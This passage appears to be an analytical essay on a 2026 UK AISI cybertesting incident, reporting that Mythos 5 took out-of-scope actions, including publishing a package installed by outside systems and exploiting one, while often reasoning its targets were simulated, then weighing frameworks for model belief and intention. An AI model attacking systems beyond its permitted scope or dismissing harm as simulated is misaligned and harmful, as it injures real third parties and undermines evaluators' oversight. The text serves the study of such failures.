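The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied a different incident from its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

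Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic found the same gap between stated belief and action by resampling. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

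In a simulated test, a model that decides it is in a simulation is correct. In Anthropic's recreation of a capture-the-flag task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. Such a run doesn't show whether the model noticed real flaws in the simulation or would have found an excuse to call any situation fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still count harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. This is sensible because the same reasoning accompanied the attacks on real systems.

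### What would count as a belief?

So far "belief" has meant whatever the model writes, answers or acts on, and for Mythos 5 these came apart. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed a stricter usage in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They ask when something inside a language model, such as a pattern of activations, represents the model's beliefs. It should meet four conditions, each to a reasonable degree:

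- **Accuracy:** it is generally right about matters on which we would expect the model to be well informed.
- **Coherence:** it fits together logically, so that a statement and its negation do not both come out as probably true.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model uses it in producing its output.

To show that Mythos 5 believed a host was simulated, researchers would first need to find a representation that distinguishes real hosts from simulated ones in cases with known answers. The representation should be accurate in general, but a single false belief would not disqualify it. The probabilities it gives for "real" and "simulated" should add up to about 100%. It should also work for websites, payment pages and company databases, because a pattern that worked only for websites might be tracking web design. Finally, changing the representation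 should change what the model does.

Anthropic's internal evidence falls well short of this. It includes a hint of "real" in 19% of the relevant actions, but no one has tested that hint as a representation for coherence or uniformity. Resampling comes closest to testing for use, but it edits the text the model reads without controlling how the model's internal representations change. If the action stays the same, either the edit failed to change the belief or the model did not use the belief, and resampling alone cannot show which.

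### What would count as an intention?

Even with an answer about belief, there would remain the question of whether Mythos 5 meant to harm anyone. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define intention through cause and effect in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Suppose an agent follows policy π when it could have followed another policy, π′. Roughly, it intends to bring about an outcome X if π′ would have served it at least as well had X been guaranteed anyway:

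E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with X fixed as it would be under π]

U measures how well things go by the agent's own goals, and E is the expected value. X must also belong to a smallest set of outcomes for which this is true. This requirement excludes irrelevant outcomes.

Let π be publishing the package and π′ doing nothing. Mythos 5 wanted the fictional company's machine to install the package and so give it the flag. If that were guaranteed, doing nothing would serve the model just as well, so it intended this outcome. If instead the 15 outside systems were guaranteed to install the package, doing nothing would still leave the model without the flag. Those installations were therefore a side effect that the model did not intend when it published the package. Its later decision to exploit one of those systems was a separate choice and needs its own test.

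Testing this would take an experiment that Anthropic did not run, in which researchers edit the transcript so that the model already has the flag and observe whether it still publishes the package. If it did, that would suggest some other purpose, or the momentum that the scope reminders revealed. The definition also depends on what the agent believes its actions will lead to, so researchers would still have to find out separately whether the model foresaw harm to real people.

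### Recovering a world model from choices

There is a mathematical result that infers an agent's picture of the world from its choices alone. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues consider an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from one another. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P. The agent can pursue any goal made up of as many as *n* steps, and its chance of success is never less than (1 − δ) times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with an error of at most

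|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 50%, an agent that handles 51-step goals with δ = 0.1 yields an estimate within about 11 percentage points of the truth. Longer goals give more accurate estimates.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of either-or goals. For example, a robot might have to use its first move to choose between "the door opens at most 20 times" and "the door opens more than 20 times", then push the door 50 times. It succeeds if it chose correctly. By changing the threshold of 20 and noting where the robot switches its choice, researchers can work out how likely the robot thinks the door is to open, without asking it anything or looking inside it.

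For the theorem to apply to the incidents, Mythos 5 would have to be reliably good at a wide range of goals in the environment where it was working. The researchers had only one run with one goal, in surroundings that Mythos 5 could only partly observe. The theorem also assumes a competent agent, so the world model it recovers is close to the truth, but the dispute about Mythos 5 concerns a belief that was false or that it may never have held.

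Such a model might not distinguish a real host from a simulated one anyway. A perfect replica of a website responds to every request exactly as the real one does, and they differ only in whether strangers suffer, which the agent may never observe. To recover a belief about whether the host is real, researchers would have to give the agent goals whose success depends on it. They could, for instance, offer a choice between a task that succeeds only if the host is real and one that succeeds only if it is simulated, so that an agent that deceived itself would risk failing.

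### Is "belief" the wrong word?

A sceptic can argue that "What does the model believe?" is a bad question. Murray Shanahan warned in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024) that words such as "believes" and "knows" encourage people to credit these systems with more human-like understanding than they have. A person who thinks a gun is unloaded usually keeps thinking so until something changes their mind, whereas Mythos 5's answers changed with the wording of the question, the promise of privacy and the compaction of its history. On this view, asking what the model "really" believed invites investigators to pick whichever answer suits them, and in July the answer they picked made the incidents look less serious. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

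The usual answer comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as having them. The system need not store those beliefs as sentences. Claims about a system's beliefs can therefore be tested, and the results differ among the three models.

For Opus 4.7, the claim "it believes that it is allowed to attack this company" correctly predicts that proof of the company's existence will make no difference and that a notice refusing access will. For the research model, "it believes that the internet is a replica" is moderately useful, since the model stopped every time its reasoning began by stating that the internet was real, but seldom when it had only the evidence. For Mythos 5, "it believes that it is in a simulation" predicts that signs of the real internet will reduce the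 attacks. They did not, so this claim from the July report fails by Dennett's own standard. "It continues unless something tells it flatly to stop" predicts Mythos 5's behaviour better, without mentioning belief.
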